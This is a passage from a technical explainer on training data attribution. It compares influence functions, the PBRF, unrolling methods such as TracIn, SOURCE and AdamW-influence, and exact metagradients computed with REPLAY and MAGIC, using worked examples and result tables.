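The non-convergence gap arises because developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. If training then continues without one example, most of the change in the model comes from the extra training. Bae and colleagues regard this as a nuisance and remove it by changing the training objective so that the current parameters are already optimal. Retraining from scratch for the original number of steps also avoids the problem, because neither model gets extra training.

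Linearization error is the difference between the exact solution to this modified problem and its linear estimate. In the three-point example with λ = 1, the linear estimate is −0.5 and the exact answer is −0.6. Solver error is the error that LiSSA or another approximate method adds when computing the linear estimate.

### The proximal Bregman response function

The modified problem is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which Grosse and colleagues later used to check their estimates for language models. For a removed example z, it is the θ that minimizes

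(1/n) Σ_i D_i(u_i(θ), u_i(θ_s)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖²

Here θ_s stands for the parameters at the end of training, whether or not they have converged, and u_i(θ) is the network's output on training example i.

The opening term penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the training data. If ℓ_i(u) is the loss on example i when the output is u, then

D_i(u, u_s) = ℓ_i(u) − ℓ_i(u_s) − ∇ℓ_i(u_s) · (u − u_s)

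This quantity, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the loss at the new output u lies above the tangent taken at the old output u_s. For the squared error ½(u − t)², it simplifies to ½(u − u_s)², which doesn't depend on the target t. If the model outputs 0.7 for a target of 1, ordinary training pulls the output toward 1, but this term keeps it at 0.7. The model therefore gains nothing from training for longer.

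The middle term subtracts the loss on z, which removes that example's effect on the model. The last term, the damping penalty, keeps the parameters close to θ_s. Together, the three terms describe how the trained model would change if it stopped fitting z but otherwise changed as little as possible.

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts by removing 20 random training examples, one at a time, and comparing the outputs of the resulting models. In regularized logistic regression, every part was small. In the neural networks, which included image classifiers, an autoencoder and a small language model, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominated. Linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller in most networks. For the language model, which they trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

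The table shows how well influence functions ranked the changes in test loss on MNIST under three definitions of the true effect:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continuing from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

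An influence score can therefore predict the PBRF accurately but fail to predict the effect of leaving the example out of training. For the multilayer perceptron, the influence function predicted almost perfectly how the trained network would adjust, but its predictions had no measurable relationship to the results of retraining without the example. These tests removed random examples, most of which have tiny effects. This may be one reason the correlations are lower than in the study by Basu and colleagues, who removed the examples with the highest scores and never retrained these networks from scratch.

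Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and that they accurately approximate the PBRF, not the effect of retraining without an example. They argue that many uses do not require the retraining effect, and they show that the PBRF can help find mislabelled examples. That is a reasonable defence of using influence functions for data cleaning, but it is not enough to support a claim that a model would have lacked some ability without a certain document in its training data, because that claim is about a different training run.

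They also varied the conditions on a network trained on a tenth of MNIST. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. In the three-point example, raising λ from 0 to 1 likewise cuts the linearization error from 0.5 to 0.1 but opens a proximity gap of 0.9. More weight decay reduced all five parts. Removing more examples sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. Depth had no strong effect.

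### How much better solvers help

Two studies from 2025 found that more accurate solvers can help considerably, at least for predicting average results over many retrainings. This would be unexpected if solver error were a small part of the problem.

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) used networks small enough that the full Hessian could be computed. The training set was 1,617 images of digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For every setting, the researchers retrained about 5,000 times, using 100 random halves of the data and 50 random seeds. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored about the same as the Gauss-Newton matrix or higher. Next came the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

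Different approximations did the most damage at different stages of training. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 3.5% of the total approximation error but 72% of the loss in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for 5% of the loss in LDS. This drop makes sense because the term that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out shrinks along with the model's errors on the training data.

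Greater depth lowered the LDS for every method, including the full Hessian. This supports Basu and colleagues' original claim about depth and means that even a perfect solver would not prevent the drop. Hong and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger models or other architectures.

In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested larger networks with ASTRA, the iterative solver that uses EK-FAC to converge faster. They measured the LDS with random halves of the data and averaged the retraining results over several seeds. For GPT-2, this meant fine-tuning 1,000 models.

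ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging its influence estimates over several trained models often raised the score to 0.6. Its largest improvement over EK-FAC was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging scored 0.6 and EK-FAC scored 0.25. EK-FAC makes extra simplifying assumptions for convolutional layers, so solver error probably explains much of its poor performance there.

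Wang and colleagues traced part of the benefit to directions in which the loss is nearly flat; the LDS fell when they kept only the high-curvature directions. Stopping the iterative series after J steps of size α has about the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. With a step size of 0.1 and 100 steps, the added damping is 0.1, which nearly removes the contribution of any direction with a curvature of 0.001. Solver error is hard to separate from the proximity gap in practice, because stopping a solver early adds unintended damping.

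A score of 0.6 still leaves large errors in the ranking. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this error to the method's assumptions, such as that the loss has a unique minimum. This explanation fits their finding that averaging over models helped more once the solver was accurate.

### Group deletions measured against the PBRF

Linearization error grows with the size of the deletion, so it matters when removing whole groups of examples. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured it using the PBRF as ground truth, which excludes the three gaps. They removed random groups from the training data of a logistic regression (30%), an MNIST network (10%) and a ResNet9 trained on CIFAR-10 (1%), and predicted the effect on 100 test examples.

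Simply adding up the individual scores ranked the groups well. But a sum that predicts almost no change might mean that no member matters much, or that large positive and negative effects cancel out. Choi and colleagues found that the squared error tended to be larger for groups whose members' scores varied more.

Their simplest correction multiplies the summed estimate by a single factor to account for the curvature lost with the removed examples. This made the predicted sizes more accurate on all three models, with a median R² of 0.891 for the logistic regression and 0.965 for ResNet9. An R² of 1 means that every prediction has exactly the right size. A fuller version splits each group into two clusters with similar gradients and rescales each cluster's parameter change separately. This is close to a Newton step restricted to two directions, so it avoids inverting a new matrix for every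 group. It raised the median R² to 0.945 for the logistic regression and 0.975 for ResNet9.

These corrections therefore fix part of the underestimation that Koh and colleagues found in 2019. But the estimates were compared with the PBRF, so even a perfect R² would not show that they predict retraining. The groups were also random, and groups of related examples, such as duplicates, could produce larger errors.

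### Tests on large language models

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times is rarely practical, so researchers often check whether a method finds training examples that they expect to be influential. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, using 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned with LoRA. They compared three methods (LiSSA, a faster approximation called DataInf, and a plain dot product of gradients) with a simple alternative that ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the query.

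One experiment mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data and measured how often the top-ranked example for a harmful answer was itself harmful. When half the data was harmful, the three gradient-based methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time on Llama 2. When only 8% was harmful, they were right at most 7.3% of the time, no better than picking at random. Representation similarity was right about 98% of the time in both cases. It was also better at finding training examples from the same category as the query and examples planted with the same hidden trigger phrase.

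These tests rely on the assumption that the most influential examples are of the same kind as the query, so they favour methods that select by resemblance. The experiments with facts and keyword search in the first section showed that this assumption is often false. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by representation similarity produced better models. That is more direct evidence of usefulness, but it measures what a model can learn from a small selected set, not what the original model would lose without it.

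Li and colleagues propose three causes for the poor results. One is that damping can overwhelm the curvature, so that the inverse Hessian becomes nearly a multiple of the identity matrix and the method reduces to a dot product of gradients. LiSSA and the plain dot product did give almost identical results in most of their tests. They argue that this happens because the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions. But low rank alone is not enough, because damping hardly changes the inverse in the directions that do curve. The result therefore depends on which directions the gradients lie in. (The plain gradient comparison may also be a better method than it sounds: *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled comparison of three Hessian approximations, cites reasons to think so.)

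Another proposed cause is uncertain convergence, since the accuracy of the gradient-based methods varied from one checkpoint to the next. The last is that changes in parameters may not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and on harmful data moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the harmless data raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 0.24 percentage points and the harmful data raised it by 90.71. This is a weaker argument against influence functions, because they multiply the parameter change by the gradient of the query, so two changes of equal length can have very different predicted effects.

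### What a replacement has to handle

A better method has to work on models that have not converged, since developers rarely train to a minimum. It also has to account for the many solutions that fit the data equally well, because the one a model reaches depends on its starting parameters and the path of training.

That path depends on the optimizer and on the order of the data, neither of which appears in the influence-function formula. Suppose training passes once through the points 1, 2 and 6, starting at θ = 0 and moving θ halfway to each point in turn. In that order, θ ends at 3.625. In the reverse order, it ends at 1.75. The table compares the influence function's prediction for removing the 6 with the result of skipping that step:

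| Order of the data | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6 | −0.79 | −2.375 |
| 6, 2, 1 | −1.42 | −0.75 |

The point matters more when it comes last, because no later steps dilute its effect. The influence function predicts the opposite. Order affects its estimate only through the final θ, which is further from 6 when the 6 came first, so the point's gradient is larger.

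Differentiating through the three steps gives the correct answer for both orders, but θ is still a nonlinear function of the data weights. In the order 1, 2, 6, the derivatives predict that removing both the 2 and the 6 changes θ by −2.75, while the actual change is −3.125. The separate effects do not sum to the joint effect because skipping the 6 leaves more of the 2's effect in place.

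## Following the training path: approximate unrolling

Unrolling traces a change in the data through the update steps of training. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, or the Hessian to be inverted, because it only describes steps that the optimizer took. The derivation is simplest for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the parameters directly against the average gradient of each batch.

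### The effect of skipping one example

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, compare two training runs that start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, except that the second run skips example j. They call the resulting difference in parameters, δ, the SGD-influence of example j.

Suppose j appears once, at step s. With learning rate η and batch size B, the runs are identical until then, and afterwards they differ by the push that the second run did not receive:

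δ_(s+1) = (η_s/B) ∇L(z_j, θ_s)

From the next step on, both runs use the same data, but they compute its gradients at slightly different parameters. For a small δ the two gradients differ by about H_t δ_t, where H_t is the Hessian of the batch at step t. Each later step therefore changes the gap to

δ_(t+1) ≈ δ_t − η_t H_t δ_t = (I − η_t H_t) δ_t

Repeating this until training ends at step T gives the product formula:

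δ_T ≈ (I − η_(T−1) H_(T−1)) ⋯ (I − η_(s+1) H_(s+1)) · (η_s/B) ∇L(z_j, θ_s)

The dot product of δ_T with the gradient of the query is the predicted change in the query. If the example appears in several epochs, the terms from each epoch are added together. For plain SGD, this sum is exactly the negative of the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the example's data weight, so it yields a metagradient, and the only approximation is the linear prediction.

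In a direction where the loss has curvature h, each factor multiplies the gap by 1 − ηh. With a learning rate of 0.1, 50 further steps shrink the gap to 0.5% of its size if the curvature is 1, but leave 95% of it if the curvature is 0.01. If the curvature is −0.1, the gap grows by 64%. So later training erases an early change along steep directions, where the data pull both runs to the same place, and preserves it along flat ones. Flat directions make the inverse Hessian extremely large, but they don't cause a problem here.

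Computing the product separately for every training example would be slow, so Hara and colleagues work backward from the query. They first set a vector u to the query's gradient at the final parameters. At each step they take the dot product of u with the gradient of every example in the batch, then replace u with u − ηHu. One pass backward through training scores all the training examples for one query.

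The pass requires the parameters from every step. One copy of GPT-2 small's parameters takes up about half a gigabyte, so a run of 10,000 steps would need 5 terabytes. (REPLAY, covered in the next section, avoids storing them all.) Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters.

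Hara and colleagues tested the formula on models trained on 200 examples, rerunning SGD without each example in turn. For logistic regression, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between predicted and actual effects was 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for Koh and Liang's influence functions. For networks with two layers of eight units, it was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. Following the training path improved the predictions in every case, but even in these tiny networks a derivative could be a mediocre predictor of the effect of removing an example entirely.

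For larger image networks, they also tried retracing only the last epoch, which found harmful training images about as well. However, their main retraining test removed the images only from the last epoch, so it could not measure what a short retrace misses about earlier epochs.

### Dropping the product: TracIn

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, omits the Hessian factors. The usual version adds up gradient products at a few saved checkpoints:

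score = Σ_k η_k ∇φ(θ_k) · ∇L(z, θ_k)

Each term estimates how much one step on example z would change the query φ at that point in training. The formula omits how later steps affect that change.

The one-parameter model from the previous section, which starts at θ = 0 and moves halfway to the points 1, 2 and 6 in turn, shows the consequence. Its learning rate is 0.5 and its curvature is 1, so each later step halves the gap. The table applies TracIn at every step instead of at a few checkpoints:

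| Skipped point | TracIn | Product formula | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| 2 | −0.75 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| 6 | −2.375 | −2.375 | −2.375 |

The TracIn column sums to −3.625, which is the total distance θ moved during training with the sign flipped. TracIn divides up this movement. Its values differ from the effects of leaving points out because later steps make up for most of an early omission.

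### Constant curvature within segments: SOURCE

Bae and colleagues keep the Hessian factors but approximate them. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each.

Take one direction with curvature σ in a segment of K steps, and let g be the example's gradient in that direction. A random batch of size B contains any one of n examples with probability B/n, so the example's average push per step is ηg/n. A push with j steps left in the segment shrinks by a factor of (1 − ησ)^j. The pushes form a geometric series:

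(g/n) · η[1 + (1 − ησ) + … + (1 − ησ)^(K−1)] = (g/n) · [1 − (1 − ησ)^K]/σ

If K is large and the learning rate is small enough, the term (1 − ησ)^K vanishes and leaves g/(nσ), which is the influence function. Influence functions therefore correspond to unrolling a very long stretch of training around a fixed minimum. Along a flat direction, the sum instead approaches ηKg/n, because the parameters have only K steps in which to move.

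The damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) behaves almost the same way if λ = 1/(ηK), the relation that Wang and colleagues gave for stopping the ASTRA solver early. With a learning rate η = 0.1, K = 100 steps and a curvature σ = 0.001, the series gives a multiplier of about 9.95 and the damped inverse gives 9.90. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore determine the damping, which is a free choice in influence functions.

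SOURCE carries an early segment's contribution to the end of training by multiplying it by about e^(−ηKσ) for each later segment. It estimates the averages from saved checkpoints, using EK-FAC for the curvature. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments for most tests, which takes about six times the computation of EK-FAC influence functions. SOURCE averages over possible batch orders, so it does not need a record of when each example appeared. This also means it gives the same result whether the order within a segment is 1, 2, 6 or 6, 2, 1.

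### Retraining tests of SOURCE

Bae and colleagues measured the LDS by retraining on 100 random halves of each dataset, several times per half. The table shows the results for a small network trained on a tenth of FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images. Hydra is a 2021 method whose fast version uses the gradient from every step but sets all the Hessians to zero.

| Method | Scores from one model | Scores averaged over ten models |
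|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions (EK-FAC) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra and TracIn both leave out the curvature factors, and their low scores suggest that these factors matter a lot. Hydra scored low even though it records every training step.

Two of the comparisons are set up in ways that favour SOURCE. TRAK is designed to average over many models, so testing it with a single model puts it at a disadvantage. The influence functions used a damping of only 10⁻⁸, far below the amount SOURCE in effect builds in, so part of the gap between them and SOURCE may come from damping rather than from following the training path.

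SOURCE also had the highest LDS on the other tasks when using a single trained model. These tasks included regression, text classification and fine-tuning GPT-2. With ten models, it came first on every task except CIFAR-10. Every method was much worse at predicting the effect of removing one example, probably because random variation between retraining runs hid that effect.

Unrolling should help most when training stops early. To test this, Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the targets in two datasets and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions had beaten TracIn on fully trained models, but here they did worse, and SOURCE did best. The same happened with linear models, where SOURCE's lead over influence functions shrank as training went on.

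Bae and colleagues also trained models in two stages. In one test, they trained a network first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then only on digits rotated by 30 degrees. They used each method to predict how removing first-stage images would affect the final model on a 30-degree digit. SOURCE computes the first stage's contribution and then shrinks it by the second stage's factor. Influence functions and TRAK cannot separate the stages, so the researchers merged the two datasets for these methods. In both the early-stopping and two-stage tests, SOURCE with one model usually beat the other methods with ten.

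This is good evidence for small and medium-sized networks, the largest of which had about 120 million parameters. Bae and colleagues caution that curvature and gradients may change drastically when a large transformer is pretrained from scratch, which would require more segments and computation.

### One stored vector per example: data value embedding

SOURCE averages away the order of the data, but large language models often see each document only once, so a document's position in training may matter. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) keeps every step and instead replaces each Hessian with the sum of ggᵀ over the batch, where g is the gradient for one example. Because these gradients use the real labels, the sum is a rougher substitute than the Gauss-Newton matrix that EK-FAC approximates, but training has already computed the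 gradients.

The product formula then becomes a recursion that runs backward from the last step:

e(z) = η g_z − η Σ_(later z′) (g_z′ · g_z) e(z′)

The vector e(z) is the data value embedding of example z. It is the example's own gradient step minus a correction for each later example with a similar gradient. If two examples have the same gradient, of length 1, and the learning rate is 0.5, the later example's embedding has length 0.5 and the earlier one's has length 0.25. An early document about quantum computing therefore keeps its influence only if few similar documents follow it.

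The embedding does not depend on the query, so after one backward pass each new query requires only one dot product per training example. The backward pass needs a matrix with as many rows and columns as a gradient has entries, so Wang and colleagues first shorten the gradients by random projection and treat the layers separately. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, the embeddings took up 171 gigabytes for 1% of the Pile, a large text collection. Computing them from recorded gradients was about 16 times as fast as preparing the equivalent vectors with LoGra, an efficient version of influence functions.

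The only network on which they compared the embeddings with retraining was a small one for handwritten digits. The predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects of skipping an image, whether they skipped it in the last epoch or in all epochs. Influence functions give an image the same score in both cases, and these scores correlated very weakly with the actual effects in each.

In Pythia-410M, the scores were briefly high at the start of training, fell and stayed low for a long time, then rose gradually until the end. The late rise fits the product formula, since late examples have fewer steps after them. These scores are estimates, but a separate experiment gives them some support. Choosing better batches only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout.

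### Matching the optimizer

Data value embedding follows the steps of SGD, but most language models are trained with AdamW. This optimizer keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each parameter. Skipping an example therefore also changes both averages, which affect later steps. With a typical setting, a gradient has a weight of 10% in the first average when it is added and 3.5% ten steps later.

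The division causes a larger mismatch. Suppose the two examples in the first batch have gradients of 3 and 1 for some parameter. On its first step, AdamW divides the gradient by its own magnitude, so it moves the parameter by about the learning rate whatever the gradient's size. Skipping the example with gradient 3 changes almost nothing, whereas under SGD it would remove three-quarters of the step. Later steps divide by an average over many batches, so the effect is less extreme.

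Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, sort the errors of unrolling methods into three groups:

- Config-level errors arise when the formula does not match the real training procedure, for example its optimizer or learning rates.
- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations such as the linear prediction.
- System-level errors, such as rounding, also affect retraining.

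Deng and colleagues identify the optimizer as the main problem in the training configuration. SOURCE has a version for AdamW-like optimizers, but it holds the optimizer's scaling fixed within each segment. Their correction, AdamW-influence, tracks how skipping an example changes the parameters and both of AdamW's running averages at every step. This replaces I − ηH with a larger matrix, which triples the computation and working memory.

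To test it, they dropped an example from one update, left everything else unchanged and measured the effect on the final loss. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for models trained with AdamW. The SGD formula is the efficient version from data value embedding.

| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
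| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Same | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Same | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The ranking reversed when the MNIST networks were trained with SGD instead. For the fully connected network at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula scored 0.71 and AdamW-influence scored 0.05. The improvement therefore comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from a generally better formula.

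### The error that remains

AdamW-influence is still inaccurate at higher learning rates. Larger steps create a larger gap between the run that skips an example and the run that includes it, and a linear approximation describes a larger gap less well. The error also builds up over the steps after the skipped example. Near the end of training, when few steps remain, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on the MNIST networks.

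The GPT-2 results show how quickly accuracy can fall. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and with sequences of 256 tokens, doubling the training set increased the number of steps from 48 to 96 and lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the correlation fell only from 0.81 to 0.79. Real training runs last for many thousands of steps, so good results on such short runs are weak evidence of how well the method would work in pretraining. Wang and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that the error stays bounded however long training lasts, but their proof requires a lower learning rate for longer runs.

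Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. The estimate adds up a term for every later training step, and each term grows with the learning rate and the square of the predicted gap. On the MNIST networks, the estimate's rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

They attribute the remaining error mainly to the linear prediction. However, AdamW-influence also replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, and for all but the smallest network it tracks only a random subset of the parameters. These shortcuts also affect the measured error, so the experiments do not show how accurate an exact derivative would be.

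The test measures the effect of dropping an example from one update, which is narrower than removing it from the dataset. GPT-2 trained for three epochs, so an example dropped from one epoch still appeared in the other two. Suppose the one-parameter model starts at 0 and moves halfway to the point 6 twice, ending at 4.5. Skipping either step lowers the result by 1.5, but skipping both lowers it by 4.5. Adding the two single-step effects gives a predicted drop of only 3, because each step partly makes up for the absence of the other. The other models in the table trained for one epoch, so for them the two kinds of removal are the same. Deng and colleagues do not analyse MAGIC, which computes the derivative without replacing the Hessian or sampling parameters.

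## Exact metagradients through a training run

Exact unrolling yields a metagradient, but it needs the model's state at every training step, which limited it to small models and short runs until 2025. Engstrom and colleagues avoided this limit by recomputing most states instead of storing them. They then found that for many ordinary training procedures, the exact derivative is infinite or useless for predicting the effect of any realistic change to the data.

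### Running training in reverse

Researchers originally wanted these derivatives, which the older literature calls hypergradients, for tuning hyperparameters. These are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. Trial and error works for perhaps 10 to 20 settings, whereas a gradient shows which way to adjust thousands at once to improve the result.

Automatic differentiation, which is used in ordinary neural-network training, finds the derivative of a program by splitting it into elementary operations and multiplying their derivatives. In reverse mode, the multiplication starts from the output, and a single backward pass gives the derivative with respect to every input, however many there are. A training run is also a program, so it can be differentiated in the same way.

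The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward computation, which for a training run are the results of every operation in every step. Storing them would take terabytes even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits, according to Engstrom and colleagues. Differentiating one training step at a time reduces this to one saved state per step, which is still too much for a large model.

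Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, avoided saving the states by undoing the training steps one at a time. They used SGD with momentum, which moves the parameters θ by a velocity v that averages past gradients g:

v_new = γ · v_old − (1 − γ) · g(θ_old)

θ_new = θ_old + α · v_new

Here α is the learning rate, and γ, often 0.9, sets how slowly the average changes. We can recover θ_old by subtracting α · v_new from θ_new, then compute the gradient there and solve for v_old. Plain SGD can't be reversed this way, because its last step depends on the gradient at the old parameters, which are unknown.

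This reversal is perfect in exact arithmetic but fails on a computer, because multiplying by 0.9 loses a little information to rounding at every step. The reversal divides by 0.9 each time, so an error grows almost 40,000-fold over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored the lost digits. This takes about 0.15 bits per parameter per step on average, roughly 200 times less memory than storing the 32-bit parameter itself at each step.

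"Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning" used exact metagradients to tune 800 learning rates at once, with separate values for each layer and each of 100 training steps. It also created a training set of ten images by adjusting the pixels of initially blank images. However, the method needs an optimizer with reversible steps and numbers in a fixed-point format, which large-scale training does not support.

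Maclaurin and colleagues also considered checkpointing, which saves the state at only some steps and recomputes the others when needed. They rejected it because they expected it to take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps, but the method that eventually worked at scale was a form of checkpointing.

### Derivatives for one weight per example

Forward mode avoids the memory problem by tracking how a change in each metaparameter affects the model as training proceeds, so it needs no record of earlier steps. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, showed that its running time grows with the number of metaparameters. This is manageable for a learning rate and a momentum setting, but for the 50,000 data weights of CIFAR-10, it would take roughly as much computation as retraining the model 50,000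 times.

For larger numbers of metaparameters, Franceschi and colleagues used reverse mode and stored every state. In one experiment, they corrupted half the labels in a set of 5,000 images of handwritten digits and gave each image its own data weight. They then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on 5,000 clean images, while limiting the total weight. The resulting weights helped identify the images with corrupted labels. They were already computing metagradients with respect to data weights, but the model was a linear classifier small enough for its whole training history to fit in memory.

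### REPLAY's backward recurrence

REPLAY, the algorithm that Engstrom and colleagues published in March 2025, works for any training procedure that consists of a sequence of differentiable steps. The state s_t contains everything that the next step needs from the previous ones. For SGD this is just the parameters. For Adam, a close relative of AdamW, it also includes the optimizer's two running averages. Each step computes

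s_(t+1) = h_t(s_t, w)

where h_t is the optimizer's update on batch t and w is the list of data weights.

Let a_t be the state gradient, the derivative of the query with respect to s_t. At the end of training, a_T is just the gradient of the query at the final state. The chain rule then gives each earlier state gradient from the one after it:

a_t = a_(t+1) · ∂h_t/∂s_t

The data weights also affect each step directly. Their contribution at step t is

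c_t = a_(t+1) · ∂h_t/∂w

The term c_t is the direct effect of the weights on the new state at step t, multiplied by the effect of that state on the query. The metagradient is the sum of c_t over all the steps.

For plain SGD, ∂h_t/∂s_t is I − ηH_t, the same factor as in the previous section's product formula. REPLAY therefore computes the same derivative as the backward pass that Hara and colleagues used in 2019, but REPLAY uses far less memory and works with other optimizers. With Adam, for example, the state includes the running averages, so the recurrence accounts for them automatically.

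REPLAY treats a_(t+1) as a constant, forms the single number a_(t+1) · h_t(s_t, w), and differentiates it with respect to both s_t and w. This avoids writing out the matrix ∂h_t/∂s_t, which would be impossibly big for a large model. The update h_t already contains a gradient, so differentiating it means running a backward pass through a backward pass. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

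### Recomputing the saved states

The recurrence uses the states in the order s_(T−1), s_(T−2), …, s_0, whereas training produces them from s_0 onward. If training is deterministic, we can recreate any state by rerunning training from an earlier saved state. Determinism requires fixing the data order, any random changes to the images and every other source of randomness. A simple scheme saves every other state and recomputes the missing ones, which halves the memory and adds T/2 training steps.

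REPLAY applies this idea repeatedly. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, saving the states at the start of k smaller segments, and repeats this with the last of those until it has k consecutive states in memory. After the backward recurrence has used these states, REPLAY deletes them and moves on to the preceding segment. The saved states form a tree in which each one branches into k others.

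With eight states, s_0 to s_7, and k = 2, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train from s_0 to s_4 and save s_4. Continue to s_6, save it, and take one more step to s_7.
2. Use s_7 and s_6 in the recurrence, then delete them.
3. Restart from s_4 to recreate s_5. Use s_5 and s_4, then delete them.
4. Restart from s_0, save s_2 on the way to s_3, and use s_3 and s_2.
5. Restart from s_0 to recreate s_1, and use s_1 and s_0.

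This takes 12 training steps, compared with 7 for ordinary training, and never requires more than four states in memory.

In general, REPLAY stores about k · log_k(T) states and runs the training procedure 1 + log_k(T) times, once to train the model and once for each level of the tree. The table shows the memory and number of runs needed for 1,024 training steps. The memory figures are for GPT-2 small trained with Adam, where each state is about 1.5 gigabytes. The number of runs does not include the backward pass.

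| Scheme | Stored states | Memory | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 1,024 | 1.5 terabytes | 1 |
| Save every other state | 512 | 760 gigabytes | 1.5 |
| REPLAY, k = 32 | 64 | 95 gigabytes | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 20 | 30 gigabytes | 11 |

Eleven runs is an upper bound. With k = 2, each level repeats only about half of the training steps, so the total is closer to 6.

The logarithm matters most for long runs. With k = 32, training for about a million steps instead of 1,024 only doubles the number of stored states from 64 to 128 and raises the number of runs from 3 to 5.

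Bergson's *MAGIC Attribution*, a guide to an open-source implementation, describes another scheme, used by default, that saves a checkpoint every √N steps in a run of N steps. Memory then grows with √N and recomputation with N√N, so long runs need much more recomputation than with REPLAY.

Engstrom and colleagues also point out practical difficulties besides the number of runs. Their implementation needs 32-bit arithmetic or a similar format, whereas developers often train models in faster 16-bit formats. Much of the specialized software that speeds up language-model training cannot differentiate a backward pass. Bergson's developers had to modify part of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, to make this work for models split across several processors.

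### From REPLAY to MAGIC

In April 2025, Ilyas and Engstrom applied REPLAY to data attribution. Their method is called MAGIC, for Metagradient-based Attribution via Ground-truth Influence Computation. The data weights enter each training step through the batch gradient:

g_t = Σ_(i in batch t) w_i ∇L(z_i, θ_t)

MAGIC has four steps:

1. Train the model with every weight at 1 and all randomness fixed.
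2. Compute the gradient of the query at the final state.
3. Run REPLAY backward through training. Whenever an example appears in a batch, add its contribution at that step to its score.
4. Use the linear prediction to estimate the effect of removing any set of examples.

Setting an example's weight to 0 removes its contribution to its batches without changing which other examples they contain. The prediction is therefore for an otherwise identical run without that example's gradients. If a developer deleted the example and reshuffled the rest, the new order could also change the result.

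The weights can also apply to units smaller than an example. The Bergson implementation can give each token its own weight, which shows which part of a document influenced the query. The document's score is the sum of its token scores.

### Two training steps by hand

The points 1, 2 and 6 show how the metagradient differs from the inverse-Hessian formula when training stops early. The loss is again ½ Σ w_i (θ − x_i)², and the query is θ. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps on all three points with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step adds 0.1 · Σ w_i (x_i − θ) to θ, so θ moves to 0.9 and then to 1.53, about halfway to the minimum at 3.

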